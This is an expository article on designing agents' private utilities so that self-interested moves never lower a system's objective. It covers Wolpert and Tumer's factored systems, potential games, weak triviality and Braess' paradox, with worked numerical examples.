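# Setting Each Agent's Utility So That Its Gains Never Lower the System's Utility

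## Private utilities, the system's utility and side effects between agents

The design of collectives is a branch of research on multi-agent systems in which a designer has one objective for the whole system, but many separate agents make the decisions and each tries to increase its own score. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions by the results it expects, such as a router in a data network, a rover on another planet, a driver or a firm. The designer has to find a score for each agent so that agents who pursue their own scores also achieve the designer's objective.

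Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, put the problem in this general form. Their list of possible uses includes constellations of satellites, planetary rovers, network routing, air traffic and power grids. A central controller often can't run such systems, because communication is too limited, the controller lacks the computing power, or nobody knows what program it should run. Designers usually modelled the whole system in detail and tuned the parts by hand, which is laborious and tends to produce systems that fail when the model is wrong. Wolpert and Tumer proposed instead that each part use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer chooses the rewards, and the parts learn how to behave. Wolpert and Tumer called their problem inverse game theory, because they started from the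 outcome and looked for interests that would lead to it, while game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, mostly reasons from the players' interests to the outcome.

### The basic terms

At a single moment of decision, each agent in a system picks an action, and the list of these actions is the joint action. The *system utility*, G, assigns a number to every joint action, and the designer wants that number to be high. Older papers call G the world utility. No agent needs to compute G or care about it. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a national economy, where an outside observer can choose gross domestic product as the system utility while the people in the economy pursue their own ends.

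Each agent has its own *private utility*, written g, which also assigns a number to every joint action. The agent tries to increase this number. The subject is difficult because g depends on the whole joint action, not just on the agent's own part of it. For example, a driver picks a route, but how long the trip takes also depends on the routes other drivers pick.

A *unilateral change* is a change in one agent's action while all the others stay the same. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action from which no agent can raise its private utility by a unilateral change. Agents that keep adjusting their actions for their own benefit, one at a time, can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium may still be bad for the designer, and even for every agent in it.

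A *side effect* is any effect of an agent's action that is not included in that agent's private utility, such as an effect on another agent's results or on later results. Side effects can be helpful or harmful.

### Three agents and two tasks

Three agents each choose between task A and task B. Task A yields 6 in total if one agent works on it, 8 if two do and 9 if all three do. Task B yields 2 in total if one agent works on it and 3 if two or three do. The system's utility, G, is the sum of the two yields. The agents on a task split its yield equally, and each agent's private utility is its share.

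| Agents on A | Agents on B | Share of each agent on A | Share of each agent on B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the agents start where the designer wants them, with two on A and one on B, for a G of 10. The agent on B gets 2. On A it would get a third of 9, which is 3, so it moves and gains 1. Its move cuts what each of the other two agents gets from 4 to 3. Their combined loss of 2 outweighs its gain of 1, so G falls from 10 to 9.

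The equal split produces this result because it gives each agent its task's average yield per agent, while G depends on what the agent adds. When an agent leaves task B to become the third on task A, A's yield rises only from 8 to 9 and B's falls by 2, so G falls by 1. But the agent receives 3 on A, 2 of which come from the shares of the two agents already there.

An agent's move can affect other agents, even harm them, and still raise the system's utility, G. When all three agents are on B, each gets 1. If one moves to A, it gains 5, the two still on B go from 1 to 1.5 each because B is less crowded, and G rises from 3 to 9. If a second agent then moves to A, it gains 2.5, the agent already there loses 2, the one left on B gains 0.5, and G rises by 1 to 10. Only the third agent's move to A raises its own share but lowers G.

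The last agent will make that move, because task A gives an agent more than task B whatever the other two do. If both others are on A, it gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If they are on different tasks, it gets 4 on A and 1.5 on B. If both are on B, it gets 6 on A and 1 on B. Game theorists call an action like choosing A dominant, and an agent that has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do. So all three agents choose A, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and the system's utility G settles at 9. Even if every agent knows all the yields and reasons perfectly, G ends up 1 below its maximum.

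The loss can be much larger with more agents. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the same rule, which they called "uniform division", on 168 simulated learning agents. Each week every agent picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. In one version, a night with y visitors yields y·exp(−y/6), which peaks at 6 visitors, and the visitors split that night's yield equally. There are four times as many agents as seven nights of 6 can hold, so the total is highest when six nights have 6 agents each and the remaining 132 agents all crowd into the seventh. But any agent on the crowded night would get a larger share on another night, so the agents spread out evenly, about 24 to a night, and overcrowd all seven. In a typical run, the average weekly total was 3.25 with uniform division, against 13.05 with the best attendance.

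### The tragedy of the commons and its relatives

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave this kind of outcome its usual name. He imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal to his herd. He would keep the whole gain from the animal, while all the herdsmen would share the damage from overgrazing, so each of them adds one. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd had made a similar argument in 1832, when he asked why the cattle on English commons were so "puny and stunted".

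In the strict sense, a tragedy of the commons leaves every agent worse off than it could have been. The term is also used loosely for any case where individual greed lowers the system utility, whoever bears the loss. The three-agent example is a tragedy only in the loose sense. When all three agents choose A, each gets 3. In the best state two agents get 4 and one gets 2, so one agent is worse off than before. No other joint action in the example would make all three better off either. A designer responsible for the system utility, G, has to worry about loose tragedies as well as strict ones.

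Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, work through an example with two highways between two towns, where travel costs grow with the load. When six travellers split evenly over the two highways, each has a cost of 83 units. A new link between the highways then creates a short cut, which would lower the cost for a single traveller alone on the network from 61 to 31. But when six travellers each take the lowest-cost path available, they settle at two on each of the three possible paths, and each has a cost of 92. In this example of Braess' paradox, adding a road raises everyone's travel cost, even though nobody has to use it. The bad outcome is stable because no traveller can do better by switching paths.

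Economists knew the opposite of the commons problem from public goods. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) defines a good as public if one person's consumption of it does not preclude consumption by others, as with a television programme or an uncongested road. Suppose three people hold one token each, and whatever they put into a common pot doubles before they share it equally. Each contributed token returns two thirds of a token to its owner and gives two thirds to each of the other two people. The owner's private utility does not count the others' gains, so a purely self-interested player keeps the token. If all three do so, the group holds 3 tokens instead of the 6 it could have had. The players do too little because the side effect of contributing is helpful, whereas the herdsmen do too much because the side effect of grazing is harmful.

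Pay in teams raises the same difficulty. Suppose three colleagues share their proceeds equally, and one of them could work an extra hour that would add 9 to the total. That colleague would receive only 3, so they won't work the hour if they need at least 4 to make up for the effort. The 1999 theory grew out of earlier work on team incentives and public goods.

### Two meanings of "incentive compatible"

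Economists use the term "incentive compatible", which sounds like a name for the solution, with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for reaching a goal among people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. A mechanism turns participants' messages into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale. According to Andrä and Broll's *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 and added incentive compatibility in 1972. A mechanism is incentive-compatible in his sense if reporting one's private information truthfully is a dominant strategy for every participant (Marginal Revolution, *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate*, 2007). Many mechanisms fail this test. For example, when a town asks residents what a new bridge would be worth to them, to decide whether to build it and whom to charge,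 a resident may name a low figure and hope that the neighbours will pay.

In the other, looser meaning, an arrangement is incentive compatible if an agent serves the system by pursuing its own utility. People probably confuse the two meanings because mechanism designers care about this one as well. The University of Minnesota's *Leo Hurwicz* repeats a description of the whole field as "the art of producing institutions that align individual incentives with overall social goals."

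Getting agents to be honest and getting them to raise G are separate problems. The three agents with their two tasks all know the yields and have nothing to report or lie about, yet G still falls to 9. In an auction where the price climbs until one bidder remains, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to him can do no better than to stay in up to that price. He therefore gains nothing by pretending, and the item goes to whoever values it most. But the winner might have been willing to pay more, as Wolpert and Tumer remark, and a designer whose G is the seller's revenue has then fallen short of the goal even though the bidders were honest.

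The theory of collectives needs the looser meaning, and makes it exact by comparing how one agent's unilateral change affects its private utility g and the system's utility G. Wolpert and Tumer thought that a designer of artificial agents could do without mechanisms for eliciting honesty. Someone designing a router can set its utility from scratch, whereas a legislator passing an anti-trust law has to add penalties to interests that firms already have. Their view seems right for software under one owner, but much less so when the agents are people, or programs that answer to somebody else, who may have their own interests and information.

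### Where side effects come from

The most common source of these side effects is *shared capacity*. In one example from the routing paper, two routers, X and Y, each have a packet to send. X can send its packet through intermediate router A or B, and Y is already using B. Suppose each packet costs 5 at A, and at B it costs 2 alone or 4 if there are two. (Costs count as negative utility, so X wants its own cost low and the designer wants the total low.) X compares 5 with 4 and chooses B. X's cost is then 1 lower than it would be at A, but Y's is 2 higher, so the total is 8 instead of 7. To serve the total, X would have to compare 5 with the full increase in cost at B, which is 6 (two packets at 4 minus one at 2), and then choose A. Conventional routing sends each packet along its own lowest-cost path and so, as Wolpert and Tumer point out, leaves out the term for the other router's traffic.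 It leaves this out even when X knows exactly what Y is doing.

Other side effects are delayed. In the same paper's simulated network, the cost of passing through a router depends on its average load over a recent period, so a packet sent now raises the cost for packets that have not yet entered the network. Even if all the routers cooperated to minimise the total cost of current traffic at each moment, they could do worse over the long run than if they followed a rule that accounted for future traffic.

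Another kind of side effect is a *result that no agent's utility counts*. In the three-agent example, the private utilities add up to G, so every loss to the system shows up as a loss to some agent. Many systems lack this property. Suppose each of several planetary rovers scores a point for every picture it sends home, and G is the scientific value of the whole collection. If two rovers photograph the same rock, both score, but the duplicate adds no scientific value. No rover's utility goes down, so an engineer who watched only the scores would not notice the problem. If the designer has also left something out of G, such as the harm done by leaving tracks across ground that a later mission wanted untouched, even agents that serve G perfectly may cause that harm.

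### Listing what each agent's action changes

A sensible first step in design is therefore to list, for each agent, whose results its action changes and whether its private utility reflects the change. This requires some knowledge of how the system works but no theory.

| Agent and action | What changes | Does the agent's utility register it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent on B moves to A | Its own share, by +1 | Yes |
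| | The share of each agent already on A, by −1 | No |
| Router X sends its packet through B instead of A | The cost of its own packet, by −1 | Yes |
| | The cost of Y's packet, by +2 | No |
| | The cost of packets that pass through B soon after | No |
| A rover photographs a rock that another has covered | Its own score, by +1 | Yes |
| | The time left for new rocks, and so the scientific value | No, and no other agent's does either |

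The list has to cover each action in each possible situation, because the same move from B to A raised G when A was empty and lowered it when A had two agents. If the agents are interchangeable, like the three in the example, one agent's list is enough for all of them.

Each "no" marks a possible fault. To check it, the designer has to work out how the action changes G and whether G rises when the agent gains. Indirect effects are hard to check. Y may respond to X's packet by changing its own route, which changes a third router's costs, and when agents learn, nobody can trace all such reactions. In their routing work, Wolpert and Tumer deliberately ignored the effects that pass through other routers' learning and called the resulting estimate "rather poor", but routing based on it still beat cheapest-path routing in their simulations. The exact version of the list, which they call the *effect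 set*, contains all agents' states, at all times, that would change if one agent's state at one moment changed.

When an agent can gain in a way that lowers the system's utility, the remedy depends on how much freedom the designer has. On a road network, the designer may add a toll, which charges drivers without changing what they want. Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of a more general method, in which the designer can replace an agent's utility outright with one that need not be related to the costs the agent incurs.

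## The condition: one agent's gain never lowers the system's utility

A designer who can replace an agent's utility needs a way to judge the replacement. Wolpert and Tumer's test compares how the agent's private utility, g, and the system utility, G, change when that agent alone changes what it does. For each such change, g and G must both rise, both fall or both stay the same, but the amounts can differ.

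### Matching signs

For any one agent, let x stand for its own action and r for the actions of all the rest. Its private utility is then g(x, r), and the system utility is G(x, r). A system is *factored* if the following holds for every agent, for every r, and for every two actions x and x′ that the agent could take:

sign[g(x′, r) − g(x, r)] = sign[G(x′, r) − G(x, r)]

The sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. All four terms contain the same r because the other agents keep their actions while this one changes its own. Wolpert and Tumer stated the definition for whole histories of a system, and a single round of decisions is its simplest case.

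In Wolpert and colleagues' wording, g ends up at least as high as before if and only if G does. Another wording is that g rises if and only if G rises. These wordings are equivalent because every change has a reverse. If g rises exactly when G rises, a change that lowers G must also lower g, since its reverse raises both. A change that leaves G the same can neither raise nor lower g.

In the example with three agents and two tasks, the agents are interchangeable and have two actions each, so checking the condition for the equal split takes only three comparisons.

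| The other two agents | This agent on A | This agent on B | Effect of switching from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on B | g = 6, G = 9 | g = 1, G = 3 | g +5, G +6 |
| One on each task | g = 4, G = 10 | g = 1.5, G = 9 | g +2.5, G +1 |
| Both on A | g = 3, G = 9 | g = 2, G = 10 | g +1, G −1 |

The signs disagree when both of the other agents are on A, and a single disagreement means the system is not factored. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) therefore calls the property "simply a bit", a yes or a no, and suggests some ways to measure how close a system comes to having it. One is the probability that a random change by one agent moves g and G in the same direction. If the other two agents chose their tasks by tossing coins, the equal split would score three quarters.

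The agents don't stay where coin tosses put them, because each does better on A. They soon reach the one situation where the signs disagree. A designer who can't make a system fully factored should therefore worry most about the signs near a Nash equilibrium, as Wolpert and Tumer advised.

Wolpert also later adopted a stricter definition of being factored at a particular joint action. The 1999 definition compared the agent's current action with each alternative. Suppose an agent's three actions give G the values 3, 2 and 1 and give g the values 3, 1 and 2. When the agent takes the first action, switching to either of the others lowers both g and G, so the system meets the 1999 definition. But an agent that has not yet found the first action would gain by switching from the second to the third, and G would fall. The later definition also compares the alternatives with each other, so the system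 fails it. A system that meets the 1999 definition at every joint action also meets the later one.

Wolpert and colleagues point out that the definition deliberately leaves out both the private utilities of the agents who stay put and changes by several agents at once. Because of the first omission, one agent's gain may still harm the agents who stay put. The second separates the definition from weak triviality, the requirement that G not fall when no agent ends up worse off.

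### The one-way version

A weaker rule, that G must not fall whenever a unilateral change raises g, is not sufficient. It stops an agent from gaining at the system's expense, but a constant private utility also satisfies it. If every agent receives 5 whatever happens, no change ever raises g, so the rule holds even when changes lower G.

A constant utility gives the three agents no reason to leave task B, where G is only 3, and no reason to stay in the best arrangement, where G is 10. An agent that leaves the best arrangement and lowers G to 9 hasn't gained anything, so the one-way rule doesn't apply to its move.

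A bonus for reaching a target has a milder form of the same defect. Suppose each agent receives 1 if G is at least 9 and 0 otherwise. An agent's g can then rise only if G rises, so the bonus never rewards an agent for damaging the system, but it stops rewarding improvement once G reaches the target. If all three agents start on B, any one of them can raise G to 9 by moving to A, which earns everyone the bonus. A second agent could then raise G to 10 by also moving to A, but its own utility would stay at 1.

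The two-way condition rules out both schemes. It requires g to rise whenever the agent's action raises G, so an agent can't be indifferent between two actions that give G different values.

### Which private utilities pass

Checking every change by every agent is slow work in a large system, and it doesn't help the designer find a suitable g. Wolpert and Tumer proved a theorem that describes all the private utilities that pass. For a single round of decisions it runs as follows: a system is factored if and only if each agent's private utility can be written as

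g(x, r) = Φ(r, G(x, r)),

where Φ is a function, possibly a different one for each agent, that is strictly increasing in G for every fixed r. The agent's own action may affect g only by way of G. The actions of the others may affect g in any way at all, as long as a higher G still means a higher g.

This form is sufficient because, if the agent changes its action while the other agents' actions r stay fixed, the first input to Φ stays the same, so g can change only through G. Since Φ is strictly increasing in G, g rises when G rises, falls when G falls, and stays the same when G does. The changes in g and G therefore always have the same sign, which is what factored means.

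For the other direction, suppose that the system is factored and again hold r fixed.

1. If two of the agent's actions produce the same G, the change in G between them is zero. The signs match, so the change in g is zero too, and both actions produce the same g.
2. Each value of G that the agent can bring about therefore goes with exactly one value of g. Define Φ(r, v) as the g that goes with G = v.
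3. Take two values that the agent can bring about, v and a higher one v′, and an action that produces each. Switching from the first action to the second raises G, so it raises g, and Φ(r, v′) is greater than Φ(r, v).

Repeating this for every r and every agent gives the functions described in the theorem. Values of G that an agent can't reach don't matter.

The original statement requires Φ to have a positive slope in G, which is slightly stronger than necessary. The cube of G, for example, has a slope of zero where G is zero, but it still works as a private utility because it always rises and falls with G. Wolpert's 2003 version requires only a strictly increasing function, so it also covers systems where G takes only discrete values and has no slope.

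Under the equal split, an agent's share when G is 9 can be 6, 1.5 or 3, depending on what the other two agents do. This is consistent with the theorem, since Φ may depend on the others' actions. But when both of the others are on A, the agent's share is 3 if G is 9 and 2 if G is 10. Φ would have to fall as G rises, so no suitable function exists.

A designer can also use the theorem to construct each agent's utility. For each combination of the other agents' actions, the designer can stretch, squeeze or shift G without reversing the order of its values. The simplest choice is to give every agent G itself, which makes a team game. Subtracting an amount that depends only on the others' actions also satisfies the condition.

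### Where the agents stop

In a factored system, any joint action that maximises G is a Nash equilibrium. No change from there can raise G, so no agent can raise its own g by changing only its own action. This argument requires only half of the condition, that g never rises unless G does.

The other half of the condition is that g rises whenever an agent's action raises G. At every Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own g by acting alone, so no agent can raise G that way either. Together, the two halves mean that the Nash equilibria are exactly the joint actions at which no single agent could raise G. Wolpert states this result in more general notation.

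In the three-agent example, this condition determines the equilibria whatever the formula for g. With all three agents on A, one could raise G from 9 to 10 by leaving. With one or none on A, an agent could raise G by joining A. The only arrangement in which no agent can raise G alone is two on A and one on B. Any factored set of private utilities therefore has its equilibria where G is 10, whereas the equal split has its only equilibrium where G is 9.

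Wolpert and colleagues concluded that a factored system can have no tragedy of the commons. This is true if a tragedy of the commons means that one agent's greed lowers G. But some factored systems also have poor equilibria, which they can leave only if several agents change their actions together. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* adds this warning, and *ABRA* (2026) repeats it for two agents that each receive their marginal contribution, the amount by which an agent's participation raises the system's objective.

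The agents reach a Nash equilibrium if the system has finitely many joint actions, the agents change their actions one at a time, and each change raises the mover's g. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) gives a short proof. Every such change raises G, so the agents can never return to a joint action they have left. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the agents must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

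The same reasoning limits how long the process can take. In the MIT lecture slides *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) bounds the length of the sequence by the number of joint actions. The number of different values of G gives a tighter limit, because each change must raise G. In the three-agent example, G can only be 3, 9 or 10, so the agents reach an equilibrium after at most two changes, although there are eight joint actions.

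In large systems both limits may be too high to be useful in practice. The bar problem, with 168 agents and seven nights, has about 10¹⁴² joint actions. G depends only on how many agents attend each night, so it has at most about 35 billion different values, but even this lower limit does not guarantee a quick result.

The conditions on the process also matter. Two agents that would each raise G by moving alone may lower it by moving at the same time. An agent that chooses from a continuous range, such as how fast to send data, could keep improving forever in ever smaller steps. An equilibrium still exists in that case if G is continuous and each agent's range is closed and bounded, because G then has a maximum.

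Guaranteeing that G does not fall is weaker than guaranteeing that it rises, because G can stay the same. Suppose two agents each pick left or right, and the designer doesn't care which, so G is always 5. One agent wants to be on the same side as the other, who wants to be on the opposite side. Neither can lower G by moving, but whenever one is satisfied the other moves, so they keep switching sides forever. The table compares what the different rules guarantee.

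| Rule for every unilateral change | Does flat pay obey it? | Is every maximum of G an equilibrium? | At an equilibrium, is G beyond any single agent's power to raise? | Must one-at-a-time gains end in a finite system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g rises, G does not fall | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| If g rises, G rises | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| If G rises, g rises | No, if any agent can affect G | Not always | Yes | Not always |
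| g rises if and only if G rises (factored) | No, if any agent can affect G | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few real agents always find their best action, and learning programs don't. Wolpert and Tumer therefore score an agent's choice by the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better, with the others' actions fixed, and call this fraction the agent's intelligence. In a factored system the score is the same under g and G, because both put the agent's actions in the same order. If a router's path is at least as good for its own utility as 90% of the alternatives, it is also at least as good for the network as those 90%. So a more capable agent serves the system better, other things being equal, even if it never reaches the best action. But the score doesn't measure how much better one action is than another, so the few better paths could be much better for the network.

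### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley reached the same condition in game theory. In 1996 they introduced potential games, in which a single function of the joint action tracks every player's gain from a unilateral change. They asked whether such a function exists for given payoffs, whereas a designer of collectives starts with the function, G, and looks for payoffs that fit it.

The function is an *ordinal potential* if it rises exactly when the player who changes action gains. A system is therefore factored if and only if G is an ordinal potential for the game that the private utilities define, so results about ordinal potentials also apply to factored systems. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) restates the known result that a game with an ordinal potential keeps the same equilibria if every player receives the potential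 instead of its own payoff. A factored system thus has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the team game in which every agent receives G. The choice of factored utility can't add or remove equilibria, but it can change how easily the agents learn, how much they need to know and which equilibrium they find.

The same paper gives a test for whether private utilities have any ordinal potential, and the test doesn't require knowing G. An ordinal potential exists exactly when there is no *weak improvement cycle*, a series of unilateral changes that returns to its starting point, in which no mover ever loses and at least one gains. A potential would never fall along such a cycle and would rise at least once, so it could not return to its starting value. The two agents that chase each other between left and right go round a cycle of four changes, each a gain for the mover, so no system utility could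 make their private utilities factored.

An *exact potential* also matches the size of each gain. If an agent's switch raises its private utility by 2.5, the potential rises by 2.5. For G to be an exact potential, every agent's private utility must have the form

g(x, r) = G(x, r) + D(r),

where D may differ from agent to agent but depends only on the others' actions. The proof takes one step. If g and G always change by the same amount when the agent changes its action, their difference doesn't change, so it can't depend on that action. Conversely, if the difference is D(r), it drops out of any comparison between two of the agent's own actions.

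*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) describes payoffs in exact potential games in this way, as a term common to all players plus a term that depends only on the opponents' actions. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) expresses the same split as the sum of a game in which all players have identical interests and a "non-strategic" game, in which no player's action affects its own payoff. Wolpert and Tumer's papers use "exact potential game" as another name for a team game, but in the usual sense a team game is only the case where D is zero for every agent.

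The difference between ordinal and exact matters when an agent is unsure what the others will do. In the three-agent example, let an agent's private utility g be G multiplied by a positive number that depends on the other two agents: 1/6 if both are on B, 1 if they are on different tasks, and 10 if both are on A. This g is factored, because multiplying by a positive number never reverses the order of G. When the agent switches from B to A, g changes by +1, +1 and −10 in the three cases, while G changes by +6, +1 and −1.

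Suppose the agent expects the other two agents each to toss a coin to choose between A and B. The probability is 1/4 that both choose B, 1/2 that they choose different tasks, and 1/4 that both choose A. Choosing A rather than B raises the expected value of G by 1.75 but lowers the expected value of g by 1.75, so an agent that maximises its expected private utility chooses B. An exact potential prevents this conflict because the agent's choice doesn't change the expected value of D(r), provided that the others' actions don't depend on that choice. The action with the highest expected g therefore also has the highest expected G.

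### A potential other than G

The existence of a potential is a reason to expect agents to settle, but it doesn't show where they will. The equal split has an exact potential too. Each task contributes the sum of yield(j)/j, the share each agent would get with j agents on the task, for j from 1 to the number actually there. The potential, P, is the total over both tasks.

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | P | G |
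|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

When an agent switches tasks, the old task's sum loses its last term, which equals the share the agent received there, and the new task's sum gains a term equal to the agent's new share. The change in P therefore always equals the agent's own gain. For example, when the agent on B joins the two on A, it gains 1 and P rises from 12 to 13.

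The agents therefore behave as if they were maximising P. If they move one at a time, each for its own gain, they must eventually stop with all three on A, where P is highest. But G is lower there than with two agents on A. So a designer who has proved that a game has a potential, even an exact one, still has to check whether G rises and falls with it.

Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has an exact potential. In a congestion game, each player chooses among shared resources, such as roads or machines, and what it gets from each one depends only on how many players use it. The bar problem with uniform division is a congestion game in each week. If y agents attend a night, each receives exp(−y/6), and the potential sums exp(−k/6) for k from 1 to y, then adds the totals for all seven nights. It is about 37.9 when every night has 24 visitors and 26.4 with the attendance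 that is best for G, so it ranks the two in the opposite order from G. That is why the agents in the simulation spread out evenly.

The road network behind Braess' paradox works the same way, but with costs instead of gains, so a driver who saves time lowers the potential. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, the six drivers' costs total 498 before the short cut opens. One driver can then take it and reduce their own cost from 83 to 81. This lowers the potential from 432 to 430 but raises the total cost to 524. A driver from the other highway then saves 1 by doing the same, which lowers the potential to 429 and raises the total cost to 552. After that, no driver can save anything by switching.

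## Why it is not enough that all agents gain together

The six drivers' own costs add up to the total cost, so any change that is good for all six is also good for the system. Wolpert and Tumer call systems like this one *weakly trivial*. They considered this property as a possible meaning of "aligned with G" and rejected it, because drivers choose routes one at a time and for themselves.

### Weak triviality and Pareto improvements

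A system is weakly trivial if any change that leaves no agent worse off also leaves G no lower. The change may involve any number of agents. In symbols, for any two joint actions s and s′,

if gᵢ(s′) ≥ gᵢ(s) for every agent i, then G(s′) ≥ G(s).

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A state is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement is possible from it. In a weakly trivial system, a Pareto improvement never lowers G.

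Whenever G is the sum of the private utilities, the system is weakly trivial, because a sum can't fall if none of its terms falls. This covers the equal split and every other rule that shares out exactly what the system produces. A system can also be weakly trivial when G isn't a sum. For example, a traffic planner might set G to minus the longest travel time of any driver on a road network, and that time can't rise if no driver's time rises.

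More generally, a system is weakly trivial exactly when G depends only on the list of private utilities and never falls as they rise. If each agent's private utility is the same under two joint actions, moving from either action to the other leaves no agent worse off, so G must be the same under both. In a factored system, by contrast, each agent's private utility depends only on G and on what the other agents do.

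Weak triviality does rule out some bad designs. If every agent's utility is constant, no change leaves any agent worse off, so the system is weakly trivial only if G never changes. The rovers that score a point per picture also fail the condition, because a duplicate picture scores as much as a new one but adds nothing to G.

If G is the sum of the private utilities, every state that maximises G is Pareto-optimal, because a Pareto improvement would raise the sum. Wolpert and Tumer claim this for all weakly trivial systems, which is slightly too strong. If G is constant, for example, every state maximises it, even when another state would be better for every agent.

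### Changes that the condition doesn't cover

Weak triviality restricts only changes that leave no agent worse off. Agents make changes that help themselves, and many of these hurt another agent, so the condition does not cover them. Wolpert and colleagues rejected a closely related condition for the same reason. Their version requires any change that improves every agent's utility to raise G as well.

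Three agents choosing between two tasks have eight joint actions, and twelve pairs of these differ in only one agent's choice. Under the equal split, weak triviality applies to only three of these pairs, those in which all three agents are on task B and one leaves for the empty task A. In the other nine, at least one agent loses whichever way the agent moves. These nine include the harmful move, in which the last agent joins the other two on A and each of those two loses 1.

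A more extreme case comes from another version of the bar problem simulation, in which only one night of the week is worth anything. If y agents attend that night, they produce 7y·exp(−y/6) and split it equally. The total is highest, at about 15.5, when 6 attend. But an agent who stays away gets nothing, so every agent gains by joining, however many others attend. If all 168 join, each receives about five trillionths and the total is less than a billionth. In the simulation, the total under equal division was very poor and got worse over time.

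Within a single week, this disastrous state is Pareto-optimal, because any other arrangement sends some agent to a worthless night, and that agent loses its five trillionths. So an outcome can have a G close to zero even when nobody can improve it without hurting somebody.

### Braess's paradox with six drivers

The bad outcome in Braess's paradox, unlike the one at the crowded bar, isn't Pareto-optimal. In Wolpert and Tumer's road network, each of the two highways has a narrow stretch, where each driver's delay is 10 times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. The narrow stretch comes first on one highway and last on the other. With three drivers on each highway, every driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

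The new shortcut costs 10 plus the number of cars on it. It runs from the end of the first highway's narrow stretch to the start of the second's, so a driver who takes it uses both narrow stretches and avoids both wide ones. Suppose one driver from the first highway tries it.

| Drivers | Cost each before | Cost each after | Change in their combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who switches | 83 | 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 | −2 |
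| The two still on the first highway | 83 | 30 + 52 = 82 | −2 |
| The three on the second highway | 83 | 53 + 40 = 93 | +30 |

The driver who switches saves 2, but the other five together pay 28 more, so the total rises from 498 to 524. Three drivers are worse off, so weak triviality doesn't apply to this change. Once a driver from the second highway has switched too, everyone pays 92, for a total of 552. The first driver, who switched to save 2, now pays 9 more than at the start.

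All six drivers would gain if the two on the short cut left it together, one for each highway, because everyone would pay 83 again instead of 92. This would be a Pareto improvement, and the total would fall, as weak triviality requires, by 54. But a driver who left alone would pay 53 + 40 = 93, which is 1 more than before, even though the total would fall by 28. The other driver on the short cut would then pay only 81 and would have no reason to follow.

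The figures come from Dietrich Braess's 1968 German paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (2005). Braess treated traffic as a continuous flow, in which one car adds nothing to the load. The short cut is therefore more tempting in his version, because a driver expects it to take 70 rather than the 81 it would take if his own car added to the load.

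Braess also calculated the results for flows of 2 and 20. With a flow of 2, everyone takes the short cut and has a travel time of 52. With a flow of 20, nobody takes it and everyone has a travel time of 160. Both results are the best possible for those flows. Of the three cases, individual choice produces a bad result only in the middle one, with a flow of 6, so testing the network only in very light and very heavy traffic would miss the problem.

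The loss can be larger in other networks. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) extends the example to two starting points with 100 drivers at each. Opening the extra link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, although the lowest achievable total stays at 300.

The Isenberg School of Management's *The Braess Paradox* reports two cases of the paradox on real roads: traffic in New York improved when the city closed 42nd Street, and a new road in Stuttgart made traffic worse until the city removed it. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the calculation, because other things may have changed at the same time.

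Experiments give better evidence that individual choice leads to the bad equilibrium. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, describe earlier work in which people who repeatedly played a routing game with Braess's paradox came close to the equilibrium. They then had large language models play the same game. These agents came closer to the equilibrium when the prompt summarised earlier rounds, gave little information about what others had done, and reported each agent's regret instead of its payoff. Regret is the amount an agent lost by not choosing its best action, so it measures what the agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. On a network like this one, an agent that gets better at finding such gains also gets closer to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

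### Neither condition implies the other

The equal split is weakly trivial but not factored, so weak triviality doesn't imply factoredness. For the converse, suppose two agents each choose a or b. The system utility G is 10 if both choose a, 5 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. Each agent receives G, plus a bonus of 100 if the *other* agent chooses b.

| First agent | Second agent | G | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility |
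|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a | b | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| b | b | 5 | 105 | 105 |

This system is factored because an agent's own choice can't affect its bonus, so any unilateral change alters its private utility by exactly as much as it alters G. But if both agents move from a to b, each gains 95 and G falls from 10 to 5. This Pareto improvement halves the system utility, so the system isn't weakly trivial.

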